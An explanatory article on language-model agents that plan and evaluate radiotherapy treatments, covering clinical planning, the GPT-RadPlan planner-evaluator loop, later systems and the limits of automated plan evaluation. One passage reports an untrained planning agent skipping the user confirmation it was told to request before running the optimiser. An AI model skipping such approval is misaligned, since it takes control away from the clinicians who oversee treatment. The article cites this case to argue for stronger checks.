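# Reliability and assurance of multimodal language-model agents that plan and check medical treatments

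## How a radiotherapy plan is made and checked

Multimodal language-model agents are AI systems that read text and images, choose actions and carry them out through other software. Medical research groups have begun to use them to design treatments. In one role the system proposes a plan, in another it judges the plan, and it repeats both steps until the plan passes. The most developed examples plan radiotherapy, which treats cancer with high-energy radiation. Doctors prescribe radiotherapy to more than half of all cancer patients, according to Maniscalco, Park and colleagues, who built one of these systems at a Dallas hospital (*Autonomous radiotherapy planning via agentic orchestration*, 2026). How far a clinic could rely on such a system depends partly on what the work requires of the people who do it now, and on the existing checks meant to stop bad plans from reaching patients.

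### From scan to plan

Planning begins with a CT scan of the patient in the position that will be used for every treatment session. The scan records the anatomy and the tissue properties needed to calculate the dose. A radiation oncologist, the physician responsible for the treatment, outlines the tumour on the scan slices, along with nearby tissue that may hold disease too small to see. A safety margin around this area allows for movement and imperfect positioning. The whole region, including the margin, is the planning target volume (PTV, or simply target volume), and it must receive the prescribed dose. Organs at risk also need outlines. These are healthy tissues whose dose must stay low, such as the rectum behind the prostate.

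The prescription states the total dose, the number of sessions and the technique. Doses are in gray (Gy), a unit of the energy radiation deposits per kilogram of tissue. Ideally, the oncologist drafts the prescription before the scan and finalises it once a plan exists. *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021), the minimum standard of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), makes the oncologist solely responsible for the prescription and the tumour outline. The oncologist may delegate the safety margin and the organ outlines, but must approve them all before approving the plan. The oncologist also supplies the dose limits for the organs.

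A planner, usually a medical physicist or a dosimetrist (a specialist in dose planning), then turns these instructions into a plan that a machine can deliver. The planner uses a treatment planning system, software that optimises the beams and calculates the dose in the patient. By Maniscalco and colleagues' count, the system has to set hundreds of thousands of parameters, covering the direction, shape, energy and intensity of the beams. Studies of AI planning mostly cover two techniques. Intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT) varies the intensity across each beam, and volumetric modulated arc therapy (VMAT) does something similar while the machine rotates around the patient.

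The calculation yields a dose for every small block of tissue, which is too many numbers to read, so planners condense them into a dose-volume histogram (DVH), a curve or table showing what share of a structure receives at least a given dose. *Automated radiotherapy treatment planning guided by GPT-4Vision* (Liu, Pastor-Serrano and colleagues, 2024) uses a prostate protocol that prescribes 70.2 Gy to the target and allows at most 34% of the rectum to receive more than 31 Gy. Planners can check this limit by finding 31 Gy on the dose axis and reading the volume from the rectum's curve at that point. They write the limit as V31 ≤ 34%, where V is the share of volume above a given dose. D is the dose that a given share of volume receives, so D95 is the minimum dose to the best-covered 95% of a structure. In the target, planners want D95 to be close to the prescribed dose.

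A DVH does not show where in a structure the dose falls. Two plans can both put 30% of the rectum above 31 Gy even if only one has a hot spot in a place the physician would not tolerate, so people who judge plans also look at the dose as a colour map over the scan. A homogeneity index measures how even the dose is inside the target, and a conformity index measures how closely the high-dose region follows the target's shape.

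### Why planners work by trial and error

The optimiser inside a planning system does not usually work on the clinical goals themselves. It minimises a cost, which in the version Liu and colleagues use has roughly this form, summed over all the blocks of tissue in each structure:

cost = Σ w(target) × (dose − objective dose)² + Σ w(organ) × (dose in excess of the organ's objective)²

Each w is an objective weight (labelled a priority in some software) that sets how much one dose goal counts relative to the others. The optimiser penalises both too little and too much dose in the target, but only too much in an organ.

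An invented example shows what the weights do. Suppose one point in the target gets 2 Gy too little and one point in the rectum gets 5 Gy too much. With both weights at 1, the penalties are 4 and 25, so the optimiser can reduce the total penalty most by sparing the rectum. If the target's weight is raised to 10, the penalties become 40 and 25, and the target's penalty is now the larger. No weight corresponds to a goal such as "34% of the rectum", so the planner can tell whether the plan meets that goal only after the optimiser has run and the software has calculated the dose. The planner then reads the DVH, changes some weights or objective doses, and runs the optimiser again.

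No one knows beforehand how good a plan a patient's anatomy allows. Where the rectum presses against the target, sparing the rectum reduces coverage of the target. Ideally the planner would stop at a plan in which no goal can improve without another getting worse (a Pareto-optimal plan), but many such plans exist for one patient, and choosing among them is a clinical judgement. *Towards Human-Centric Intelligent Treatment Planning for Radiation Therapy* (Jafar and Jia, 2025) describes a review loop around the planner's own loop of adjustments. The physician checks whether the plan fits the clinical intent, the physicist checks its technical side, and the planner returns to the software to address their comments. If the goals cannot be met, Xia and colleagues want the planner to agree a compromise with the oncologist and record it.

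One optimisation typically takes 5 to 30 minutes of computing, and Maniscalco and colleagues say planning usually takes 3 to 7 days in total. At their institution, the mean time from the physician's approval of the outlines to the finished plan was 66.5 hours, though much of that was presumably spent waiting.

Planning also produces uneven results. In *Interobserver variability in radiation therapy plan output*, Berry, Boczkowski and colleagues (2016) gave 40 planners on five campuses of one institution the same scan and outlines of a patient with oesophageal cancer. They scored each plan against an ordered list of dose criteria. The scores ran from 80.24 to 135.89, but the mean was 128.7 and the median 131.5, so most planners did about equally well and a few did much worse. Years of experience, job title and campus did not predict which planners did much worse.

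In an earlier study, *Variation in external beam treatment plan quality*, Nelms, Robinson and colleagues (2012) sent planners one prostate case together with the exact scoring formula, which had 14 components. The 125 plans they analysed still varied widely in quality. Quality had no significant link to the planning software or the planner's certification or education, and a negligible correlation with experience or confidence. They attributed the variation to a general "planner skill". The results of both studies fit badly with Jafar and Jia's view that the planner's experience is among the main causes of uneven quality. Each study used a single patient, so neither can show which kinds of case lead to such differences. But within each study, everyone had the same anatomy and goals, so the remaining difference was mostly in how each person steered the optimiser, which is the part of the job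 an AI agent would take over.

The people who judge plans also disagree. *Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment* (Cagni and colleagues, 2021) reports how physicians and physicists from one department scored the same plans for throat cancer. With three plans per patient, the median pair of observers gave the same raw score a third of the time. Reducing the scores to two classes raised agreement only to 67% (81% in the patients who had five plans). These were complicated cases with three dose levels, and observers might disagree less about simpler tumours. Clinics also approve plans that miss some of the written goals. Across the 60 past cases that Maniscalco and colleagues examined, the clinical plans, which human staff had made for the same patients, met on average 85.2% of the documented dose criteria. Evidently not every line in a protocol is a hard goal, meaning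 one that a plan must meet to be acceptable.

### The checks before treatment

The oncologist approves the plan first, after reviewing the outlines, the coverage of the target and the dose to each organ. The oncologist also has final responsibility for the plan's quality.

Next is the physics plan review, which a qualified medical physicist, or someone under that physicist's supervision, should complete before the first session. Much of the review involves checking that the plan is for the right patient and uses the right scan, that its dose matches the prescription in the record system, and that the isocentre, the point around which the machine rotates, agrees with the marks on the patient's skin. Xia and colleagues cite an analysis of a US incident database in which 15% of reported events involved a wrong isocentre. In *Strategies for effective physics plan and chart review*, AAPM's Task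 Group 275 counted 112 high-risk failure modes relevant to this initial review. *AAPM task group report 275.S* cites a 2015 survey in which only 82 of 114 responding institutions reported doing the review.

The next step is an independent dose calculation, in which a separate program recomputes the dose from the plan's machine settings. Xia and colleagues expect the two results to differ by less than 5%. Clinics have made second calculations since the 1950s, according to *Monitor unit verification for Varian TrueBeam VMAT plans using Monte Carlo calculations*, and AAPM (2021), the report of Task Group 219, still treats them as a mainstay of quality assurance. Older programs compare the dose at a single point, while newer ones compare it across the whole volume. The two calculations are usually not fully independent, however. *Commissioning of the Mobius3D independent dose verification system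 for TomoTherapy* points out that both programs generally rely on the same measurements of the machine's beam, so an error in those measurements can affect both results without showing up in the comparison.

For IMRT and VMAT plans, staff finally run the plan on the treatment machine without the patient and measure the dose with detectors. This tests whether the machine can deliver the dose the software calculated, which is uncertain when the metal leaves, dose rate and rotation all change together. Clinics differ in how much disagreement they accept between the measured and calculated doses. AAPM's *Tolerance Limits and Methodologies for IMRT Measurement-Based Verification QA* (2018) describes the limits as neither well defined nor consistently applied across centres.

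Radiation therapists, who operate the machine, complete their own checklist before the first session, and a physicist or a delegate checks the chart again at least once every five sessions. Some items, including the prescription and the isocentre, appear on several lists on purpose. If a clinic's only physicist is also the planner, Xia and colleagues want a certified dosimetrist to review the plan independently.

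When an AI makes the plan, it matters which of these checks assess its quality. The second calculation and the measurement verify that the patient will get the dose shown on the screen, so a plan that gives the rectum far more dose than necessary will pass both if that dose is accurate. The physics checklist includes an item on whether the dose figures are reasonable, but Xia and colleagues focus on the plan's integrity and set aside what makes it optimal. The physician is therefore the main judge of quality, and usually has no better plan for the same patient to compare it with. Jafar and Jia argue that clinics frequently accept inferior plans without knowing it. They cite an analysis of one clinical trial in which 9.1% of patients had plans with an avoidable 10% increase in the risk of complications.

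### What the AI terms mean

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large bodies of text to predict and generate text. Ding, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology*, name hallucination, in which the model produces plausible but wrong statements, as its well-known weakness. A multimodal model, as Fu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Intelligent Support for Radiotherapy*, processes medical images together with clinical text. In planning, the images mostly show the dose distribution, and the model can receive the DVH as a table.

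An agent is a language model that works toward a goal by repeatedly choosing a step, calling other software to carry it out and reading the result. Here that software is the treatment planning system, which the agent operates through a scripting interface, as a human planner would with a mouse. In GPT-RadPlan, which Liu and colleagues built at Stanford, the model both evaluates the plan and proposes new objective weights.

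Ordinary code can do some of the work in such a system. For example, it can check whether V31 for the rectum is below 34% by comparing two numbers. A test like this, which uses measured values and no language model, is called a computed check. Ding and colleagues recommend keeping such logic separate from the component that writes the text.

Reliability here means how consistently a system produces acceptable plans across different patients, across repeated runs on the same patient, and in unusual cases. A good average does not establish it. Ding and colleagues describe a test in which five models, all released before October 2024, reached expert level on 100 multiple-choice questions about radiotherapy physics, but performed notably worse when the testers replaced the correct answers with "None of the above". Newer models may well do better on that exam, but a reliability test has to check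 whether a model that knows the usual answer also notices when it is missing.

Error detection is a check's ability to catch plans that should not go ahead. Its most dangerous failure is a false approval, which means accepting a plan that should have been rejected. Suppose an AI planner gets 95 plans in 100 right and an AI evaluator catches four of the five bad ones. One patient in 100 would then have a bad plan approved. Assurance means showing, with evidence, that figures like these hold for a stated use and are good enough for it. That use includes the tumour type, the clinic's software and the amount of human review. The written argument is called an assurance case. The one-in-100 figure would need to be measured again for a clinic whose patients are harder to plan for, or for a new version of the model.

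### Why most of the evidence comes from radiotherapy

In radiotherapy, a planning system calculates the dose from any set of beam settings before anyone receives treatment, whereas in most of medicine the result of a treatment decision appears in the patient weeks or years later, and nobody sees what the alternative would have done. An agent can therefore try a plan, use the calculated dose to find what is wrong, and revise the plan without harming anyone. Researchers can also rerun old cases and compare the agent's dose with that of the clinical plan. Ding and colleagues add that many critical decisions in the specialty already rest on structured data, such as dose-volume statistics and session schedules, and on published guidelines that a program can consult.

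The software calculates dose, not whether the patient will be cured or injured. The scores in these studies also cover only written goals. Maniscalco and colleagues concede that physicians convey some of their wishes orally, and that a plan meeting every documented criterion may still fall short of what the treating physician wanted.

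## The planner-evaluator loop, step by step

GPT-RadPlan automates the trial and error of planning with two nested loops. In the inner loop, an ordinary optimiser finds the beam settings that minimise a weighted objective function. In the outer loop, a language model evaluates the plan, changes the weights and reruns the optimiser. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images as well as text, for the outer loop. From here on, the "planner" is the role that proposes the settings for a plan, the "evaluator" is the role that judges the finished plan, an "iteration" is one pass through the outer loop, and "human planners" are people who do this work.

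### What the optimiser minimises

Written out in the notation of Liu and colleagues, the cost outlined earlier is

cost(x) = Σ wₚ([Ax]ₚ − dₜ)² + Σ wₛ Θ([Ax]ₛ − dₛ)([Ax]ₛ − dₛ)²

The optimiser can change only x, a list of intensities. The software divides each beam into many narrow beamlets, and x holds one number for each of them. A is a large table, the dose influence matrix, which gives the dose that each beamlet delivers to each block of tissue per unit of intensity. Multiplying A by x therefore gives the dose everywhere in the patient. [Ax]ₚ is the part of that dose that falls in target p, and [Ax]ₛ is the part that falls in organ s. The objective doses are dₜ and dₛ, with weights wₚ and wₛ. Θ equals 1 when the number in its brackets is positive and 0 otherwise, which is what limits the organ's penalty to excess dose. (The printed equation lacks the square on the organ term, but the text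 beside it describes a squared penalty.)

The optimiser must also keep every intensity non-negative and make D95 in each target equal the prescribed dose. The D95 condition limits the damage if the language model picks poor weights, because 95% of each target must still receive at least the prescribed dose. The weights can still affect, for example, the hot spots in the target, the dose to its coldest 5% and the dose that spills into each organ.

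An invented case with a single beam shows why weights are hard to choose. Suppose the beam gives x Gy to the tumour and 0.6x Gy to an organ behind it. The objective is 70 Gy for the tumour and 30 Gy for the organ. Without the condition on D95, the optimiser minimises

wₚ(x − 70)² + wₛ(0.6x − 30)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = (70wₚ + 18wₛ) / (wₚ + 0.36wₛ)

With wₚ fixed at 1, the organ's weight has this effect:

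| Organ weight wₛ | Tumour dose | Organ dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69.3 Gy | 41.6 Gy |
| 1 | 64.7 Gy | 38.8 Gy |
| 10 | 54.3 Gy | 32.6 Gy |

The first tenfold increase in weight lowers the organ dose by 2.8 Gy and the next lowers it by 6.2 Gy, so the response is far from proportional. No weight brings the organ dose down to 30 Gy, because the tumour would then get only 50 Gy. Doubling both weights leaves the doses unchanged, since only the ratio of the weights matters. Even in this example, finding the weight that gives the organ, say, 36 Gy requires solving the formula, and a real plan has no formula this short.

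If the condition on D95 is restored, the single beam has to deliver 70 Gy and the organ gets 42 Gy whatever the weights are. A real plan has many beamlets arriving from many angles, so the optimiser can hold the target dose steady while it moves dose from one organ to another, guided by the weights.

### The outer loop

Before the outer loop starts, the program loads the clinical protocol and a few reference plans, and takes an initial dose distribution and DVH for the patient. It then repeats five steps, up to a maximum number of iterations:

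1. The evaluator judges the latest plan and writes feedback.
2. A memory module stores the dose images, the DVH and the feedback.
3. The planner turns the feedback and the recent history into a new set of weights.
4. The optimiser computes a new plan with those weights.
5. The evaluator decides whether the new plan is satisfactory. If it is, the loop stops.

As described, the evaluator judges every rejected plan twice, first for a yes-or-no decision in step 5 and then for feedback in step 1 of the next iteration. Two separate calls to a language model could give conflicting judgments of the same plan. But the published prompt has the model give its decision and reasons together, so the actual program may make only one call.

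Liu and colleagues print both prompts. Each begins by asking the model to act as an impartial and objective radiation oncologist. The evaluator's prompt then supplies the protocol, the DVH as a table, some summary statistics and images of the dose. The model has to check the protocol's limits, and also whether the dose is uniform within the target, fits the target's shape and falls off sharply outside it. It must first copy the relevant entries from the table, then restate each one in words (this percentage of this organ receives more than this dose), and only then compare them with the limits. It ends by giving a decision in a set format and listing whatever falls short. If every factor is satisfactory, it must answer that no improvement is needed. The prompt also warns the model not to let the order of the responses affect its judgement. This looks like a leftover from a task that compared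 several plans side by side, because the loop presents one plan at a time.

The planner's prompt describes how an optimiser balances competing objectives, with parameters that set how much each one matters. It includes the DVHs and weights from the reference plans and from earlier iterations on the same patient, along with the evaluator's suggestions. The planner must end its answer with one machine-readable line that gives a weight for every structure. The head-and-neck version requires ten weights, for three targets, six organs and the body as a whole. The paper's abstract also mentions adjusting dose objectives, but in the algorithm and in this prompt the planner returns only weights.

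The published planner prompt does not include the clinical protocol, so the planner has to infer the goals for the patient's plan from the evaluator's suggestions and, indirectly, from the reference plans. If the evaluator misses a limit that the plan breaks, the planner is unlikely to detect the violation. The prompt also gives no range for the weights, so the model has to infer a sensible scale from the examples.

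The planner depends heavily on three reference plans, selected by hand from approved plans for the same tumour site and protocol. The prompt includes them as examples, a technique called in-context learning, and they help the planner choose both its first and later weights without changing the model's parameters. Liu and colleagues used the same code for prostate and head-and-neck patients, changing only a configuration file with the reference cases, the physician's requirements and a few machine settings. This makes the system easy to move to a new tumour site, but three unrepresentative examples could mislead it, a risk the paper acknowledges. The weights in the examples also depend on the optimiser that used them, so a clinic that changed its planning software would probably need new examples.

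### One iteration

Suppose the optimiser has finished a plan for a prostate patient. (The numbers are invented, except for the protocol's limit on the rectum.) The software turns the dose into images and a table. The evaluator reads from the table that V31 for the rectum is 41%, above the protocol's limit of 34%. The bladder is within its limits, and the dose looks even across the target in the images. The evaluator therefore marks the plan as needing improvement and gives the rectal dose as the reason.

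The program stores the plan and the feedback, and passes them to the planner with the patient's history. For this patient, a rectum weight of 2 gave 46% and a weight of 5 gave 41%. The reference plans used weights of about 15. The planner proposes 12 and leaves the other weights unchanged. Code reads the line of weights and passes it to the optimiser, which recomputes the intensity of every beamlet. In the new plan the rectum is at 33%, but the bladder slightly exceeds its limit because more of the dose now passes through it. The evaluator rejects this plan as well, and the next iteration has to bring the bladder back within its limit without losing the improvement in the rectum.

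The two real runs that Liu and colleagues illustrate followed a similar course. In the prostate case, the agent first evened out the dose in the target, then lowered the dose to the rectum and bladder, finishing in three steps. The head-and-neck case took six steps, with the doses to the oral cavity and larynx improving last. Across the study, the system needed 3 to 6 iterations and about 2 to 3 hours, without human supervision. The resulting plans gave most organs a lower average dose than the clinical plans did.

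An outer loop can also run without a language model. Liu and colleagues also tried Autoplan, a script that adjusts weights and dose limits by rules drawn from experience, and it took 7 to 10 iterations. Bayesian optimisation, a general search method that builds a statistical model of how settings affect results, took more than 50 iterations.

### What happens at the iteration limit

The algorithm returns the current weights when the evaluator accepts the plan or when the loop runs out of iterations. As written, its output does not indicate which happened. A clinic would have to add that information, or a physician could mistake a rejected plan for an accepted one.

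The last plan may not be the best one either. *RadOncGym* (Miao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a public test environment in which an agent tunes weights for head-and-neck plans and may run the full optimiser up to three times. In runs that reached a third plan, that plan beat the best earlier one 65.5% of the time. In the rest, returning the third plan would have gained nothing or made things worse. RadOncGym avoids this by using code to compare all completed plans and return the one that breaks the dose criteria by the least on average. Its agent was a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, working with a different optimiser, so the figure does not apply directly to GPT-RadPlan. But this comparison takes little computation, and there seems to be little reason to leave it out.

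The loop may also reach its limit often in difficult cases. Liu and colleagues report that their head-and-neck plans could not meet all the clinical requirements, which is also common in clinics. Their evaluator has a clear instruction for a plan that meets every requirement, but none for a patient for whom no such plan exists. Those runs must have ended either with the evaluator accepting a plan that missed a requirement or with the loop reaching its limit, and the paper does not report how many ended each way. In RadOncGym, where Miao and colleagues scored plans on ten criteria, the expert reference plans met every applicable criterion in 15.0% of cases and the agent's plans did so in 20.5%. An evaluator that required plans to meet every applicable criterion would therefore reject most of the expert plans.

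The other weakness is that GPT-4V writes the feedback, acts on it and then decides whether the result is good enough. The prompts separate the planner and evaluator roles, but the same network fills both, so an error about what makes a good plan could affect both the plan and its approval. Liu and colleagues want physicians to supervise the system continuously, and suggest adding automatic checks that flag unusual plans or departures from guidelines.

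### Other ways to divide the decisions

Later systems keep the outer loop but distribute its decisions differently. *A feasibility study of automating radiotherapy planning with large language model agents* (Wang and Liu, 2025) presents GPT-Plan, in which one agent plays a dosimetrist and another a physicist. Together they generate plans and evaluate them against criteria fixed in advance. The agents work with text, and the study lists vision models' inaccuracy in reading dose images as a limitation. GPT-Plan retrieves past plans instead of using a fixed set of examples, and it has a self-reflection step to catch hallucinations. Its division of labour looks more like a clinic's than GPT-RadPlan's does, but both agents run on the GPT-4 family, so the physicist agent is much less independent of the dosimetrist agent than the job titles suggest.

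*Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes the separate evaluator. A single agent, running on GPT-4.1, operates Eclipse, a commercial planning system that many clinics use, whereas GPT-RadPlan used matRad, an open-source research program. "Zero-shot" means that the agent sees no example plans from other patients. At each step, ordinary code calculates how far the plan is from each clinical goal. The agent receives these differences, along with the settings and results of every earlier step, and must write out its reasoning before it proposes new settings.

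This agent changes the objective doses instead of the weights. In the one-beam example, with both weights at 1, lowering the organ's objective from 30 to 20 Gy reduces the organ's dose from 38.8 to 36.2 Gy and the tumour's from 64.7 to 60.3 Gy. Changing an objective dose is therefore a second way to adjust the same trade-off. Experienced human planners usually set an organ's objective below the dose they want it to receive, a habit that Yang and colleagues had to spell out for the model. This is usually necessary because a squared penalty shrinks to zero as the dose approaches the objective, so an objective set exactly at the goal has little effect when the dose is near it.

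Yang and colleagues ran 20 head-and-neck cases with and without written advice on the usual range of the settings and the direction in which each one pushes the dose. The maximum dose to the spinal cord (plus a 5 mm margin) averaged 44.5 Gy with the advice and 48.9 Gy without it. The paper prints the constraints for only one case, where the limit was 45 Gy. The median dose to the pharynx rose from 39.9 Gy with the advice to 49.2 Gy without it. So the model's general knowledge was not enough to steer this optimiser well. GPT-RadPlan supplies the missing knowledge through its three reference plans instead of written instructions.

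Yang and colleagues' example run shows what an agent can learn from a patient's own planning history. The goal was to keep the maximum dose to the mandible below 70 Gy. The agent lowered the objective as far as 58 Gy, but the dose stayed at around 70 Gy while the optimiser's penalty rose. It concluded that lowering the objective further might reduce target coverage, and relaxed it. A human planner would probably have done the same. In this design, though, the same agent both tries to improve the plan and decides how much improvement is possible, and the paper gives no explicit rule for when it should stop.

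*An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (Wang, Xiao and Chang, 2026) describes a system built in San Diego in which a person makes more of the decisions. It plans treatment with protons instead of the usual X-rays. A separate network, trained by trial and error, first generates five plans for the patient without a language model. If none is good enough, the user picks one and types a request, such as sparing the left parotid gland more. A chatbot agent passes on the request, an evaluation agent calls ordinary functions to compute doses and look for broken criteria, and a planning agent searches the other plans for one closer to what the user wants. The planning agent then proposes changes to the dose limits and weights, and the optimiser is supposed to run only after the user confirms them.

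The planning agent uses Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, which Wang and colleagues trained further on 42 hand-corrected planning requests. Their comparison with the untrained version shows how a planner can go wrong even when its general approach is sensible. In one case, the user wanted less dose to four organs, including the left optic nerve, with no loss of target coverage. The untrained model incorrectly attributed an earlier plan's sparing of the nerve to a weight of 2.0. That plan had kept the weight at 1.0 and set a much stricter dose limit, 26.46 Gy instead of 54 Gy. The model then raised the weights of all four organs to 2.0. The maximum dose to the nerve barely changed, from 54.6 to 54.4 Gy, presumably because it was already so close to the 54 Gy limit that there was almost no penalty for the weight to multiply. The share of the main target receiving the full dose fell from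 94.2% to 85.2%.

The trained version itself tightened the nerve's dose limit to about 48.5 Gy and lowered the nerve's dose to 49.1 Gy, with 93.6% of the target fully covered. However, the test included only eight plans, and the trained version was not clearly better on all of them.

The untrained model also failed to ask the user to confirm its changes, although it was instructed to. Confirmation is a weak safeguard if it depends on a language model requesting it. It would be safer for the surrounding program to block the optimiser from starting until the user has approved the change.

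| System | Who judges the plan | Who proposes changes | What guides the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-RadPlan (Liu and colleagues) | GPT-4V as evaluator | GPT-4V as planner | Three reference plans, recent iterations |
| GPT-Plan (Wang and Liu) | Dosimetrist and physicist agents, against set criteria | The same pair of agents | Retrieved past plans |
| Zero-shot agent (Yang and colleagues) | The planning agent, using differences that code computes | The same agent | All earlier iterations, written advice on the optimiser |
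| Proton system (Wang and colleagues) | Evaluation agent with computed doses, and the user | Trained Qwen3-14B, subject to the user's confirmation | Other automatic plans for the same patient |

Maniscalco and colleagues went further in dividing the work, with seven specialised agents in their Dallas system.

### Does a separate evaluator improve the plan?

These studies differ in patients, models and planning software, so comparing their results would reveal little about the roles. RadOncGym keeps much more of the setup constant. It uses 60 head-and-neck patients, each with ten dose distributions predicted by other AI models, and the optimiser tries to reproduce the predicted dose. The agent sets 12 weights over 16 turns. It may run the full optimiser on three turns, and on the others it gets a quick estimate from a statistical model. Miao and colleagues measure how much each plan reduces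 the average violation of the ten dose criteria, compared with a starting plan in which every weight is 1. The starting plan exceeds the criteria by about 1.6 to 1.7 Gy on average.

With 16 turns and three full optimisations, GPT-5.6 Sol reduced the violation by 0.613 Gy, while the best conventional search method reduced it by 0.236 Gy under the same limits. A conventional search with 64 turns and three full optimisations reduced it by 0.484 Gy, and one with 16 full optimisations reduced it by 0.649 Gy. The language model's advantage here was mostly speed, as it took about 27 minutes per case, compared with 38 and 123 minutes for those two longer searches. This is consistent with GPT-RadPlan needing far fewer iterations than Bayesian optimisation.

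Detailed feedback mattered less than one might expect. Miao and colleagues ran a version in which the agent got a single overall score instead of results for each criterion and a picture of the DVH, and could not choose when to run the full optimiser. This version still reduced the violation by 0.590 Gy. Most of the benefit evidently came from how the model chose weights, and the single score was nearly enough to guide those choices.

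They also compared three ways of arranging the roles, all using GPT-5.6 Sol. In the first, the planner works alone. In the second, which they credit to GPT-RadPlan, an evaluator first writes an assessment for the planner. The third adds a critic, which reviews a proposed change before the program carries it out. The critic acts only when the planner proposes one of its full optimisations, and it may ask for one revision but cannot alter the weights itself. They tested each arrangement with three kinds of memory. The planner alone reduced the violation by 0.59 to 0.61 Gy, and the version with a critic did about the same. The version with an evaluator did worst with every kind of memory, reducing the violation by 0.52 to 0.54 Gy.

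The evaluator version did 0.07 to 0.09 Gy worse than the main critic version. The difference is modest, but the 95% intervals excluded zero, so it is probably not just due to which patients were in the sample. There is no such interval for the evaluator against the planner alone, though the averages differ by almost as much. Each arrangement also ran only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary on a repeat. The evaluator may have hurt because its instructions put target coverage and critical organs first, while the score counts all the criteria equally, so its advice could have steered the planner away from the plans that score best. The study does not test this explanation.

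The result casts doubt on whether a second opinion from the same model improves the weights. It has little bearing on whether an evaluator can stop bad plans from reaching patients, because the evaluator in RadOncGym only gives advice. The planner decides when to stop and code picks the final plan, whereas in GPT-RadPlan the evaluator's verdict ends the loop.

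## How the evaluator judges a plan

In GPT-RadPlan, the evaluator's verdict ends the loop, so a fault that the evaluator misses can end up in the final plan. The evaluator receives dose images, a DVH table and statistics that code calculates from the table. Liu and colleagues describe an image expert and a DVH expert, whose findings GPT-4V combines into feedback for the planner. Both experts are also GPT-4V, and the printed prompt puts all of these inputs into one request.

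### Dose images

A dose image shows where the dose goes, so it can reveal a hot spot against the rectal wall or a cold corner of the target. It can also show high dose in tissue that nobody outlined, which therefore has no DVH.

GPT-4V is prompted to look for red inside the target and none outside it. The prompt does not give a dose for red, so the model has to take the scale from the image. Suppose the software uses red for every dose above 90% of the plan's maximum. A plan that gives the target an even 70 Gy and peaks at 74 Gy will look red throughout the target. If a second plan has the same 70 Gy but a hot spot of 84 Gy, red starts at 75.6 Gy, so only the hot spot is red. A model that takes red as the sign of a good dose would accept the hot spot and judge the rest of the target too cold. A fixed scale prevents this, but every dose above the top of the scale then has the same colour,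 so 84 Gy can look like 74 Gy.

The wording also assumes a single prescribed dose. This suits the prostate cases, and the printed prompt is evidently the prostate version, since it mentions the rectum and bladder. In the head-and-neck protocol, the three targets should get 70, 56 and 52 Gy. On a shared colour scale, only the 70 Gy target should be red, so a model that followed the prostate wording would recommend more dose to the other two.

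An image also covers only one slice. Liu and colleagues calculate dose on a 2.5 mm grid, so a target 15 cm long spans 60 slices. If the program sends only a few slices from the middle, the evaluator cannot see a hot spot near the top or bottom.

Liu and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4V read the images correctly. Readers cannot infer this from the quality of the finished plans, because a planner can reach a good plan from the DVH even if it reads the images poorly.

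### The DVH as text

GPT-4V receives a table in which the first column lists doses and each other column gives the share of one structure that receives more than that dose. A limit such as 34% of the rectum above 31 Gy corresponds to a single cell, so the model does not have to estimate anything from a colour.

However, the table can be too coarse to show whether a plan meets a limit. The platform built by Maniscalco and colleagues prints one row per gray to limit how much text its agents have to read. Suppose a protocol requires at least 95% of the target to receive 58.5 Gy, and the rows for 58 and 59 Gy show 98% and 93%. A straight line between the rows gives 95.5% at 58.5 Gy, but a target's dose-volume curve bends sharply in that range, so the actual value could be on either side of the limit.

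The table can also be too long for a model to read reliably. Ten structures with a row for every gray up to 75 make 750 numbers, and a model that reads the wrong column could judge the bladder by the rectum's dose. Because GPT-RadPlan's prompt includes a copying step, anyone can spot such an error by comparing the copy with the table. Code could make that comparison every time, but Liu and colleagues don't describe such a step.

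The evaluator also needs an organ's volume to apply limits set in cubic centimetres (cc). Many protocols limit the dose to the hottest 0.03 cc of an organ, but the table gives volumes as percentages. That 0.03 cc is 0.1% of a 30 cc organ and 1% of a 3 cc organ.

A DVH doesn't show where in an organ the dose falls, and some faults can barely register in it at all. Dose that spills into tissue without an outline appears only in the column for the whole body. If the scanned part of the body measures 30,000 cc and 5 cc of muscle gets 75 Gy, that muscle is 0.017% of the scanned volume, which a table with one decimal place rounds to zero.

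### Numbers that code computes

The statistics in the prompt spare the model some of this reading. Code can compute a dose value from the full data instead of the printed rows, and it gives the same answer every time. But a statistic shows only what its formula includes. Liu and colleagues use this homogeneity index to score their plans:

HI = 100 × (D5 − D95) / prescribed dose

D5 is the minimum dose to the hottest 5% of the target. A homogeneity index (HI) of zero means the dose is even across the target, except possibly in the hottest and coldest 5%, because the formula ignores how high or low the dose goes there. GPT-RadPlan's prostate plans had an average HI of 2.43, which is close to ideal, but the lowest dose in the target averaged 63.8 Gy against a prescription of 70.2 Gy. The clinical plans were worse on both measures. An evaluator given only the HI could not detect that part of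 the target was more than 6 Gy short.

Their conformity index is

CI = (target volume inside the high-dose region)² / (target volume × whole high-dose region)

where the high-dose region is all tissue that gets at least 95% of the prescribed dose. A perfect match gives 1. Take an invented target of 100 cc. One plan covers 95 cc of it and spills 15 cc outside, so its CI is 95² / (100 × 110), or 0.82. Another covers only 90.6 cc and spills 9.4 cc, which also gives 0.82. The second plan leaves almost twice as much of the target short of dose, and the index does not distinguish them. Nor does it depend on whether the spilled dose lands in muscle or in the bowel.

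The evaluator can also calculate correctly from the wrong inputs. The Dallas platform identifies each structure from the scan's metadata and a list of aliases, so a mislabelled organ could get another organ's limits. To choose the limits, the platform first looks for a physician's directive for the patient. If there is none, it uses a sheet of limits for the tumour site and session schedule. If there is no such sheet, it uses the institution's general safety criteria, which a plan can meet in full without doing what the physician wanted.

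Liu and colleagues announce experiments to find the best architecture for their evaluator, which could have shown how much each input contributes. The results section of their 2024 paper contains no such experiments and instead compares finished plans. The abstract of the 2025 journal version also describes only comparisons of finished plans. Testing how much the images contribute would not be hard. Researchers could plant known faults in a set of plans, such as a hot spot outside every outline, and count how many the evaluator detects with and without the images.

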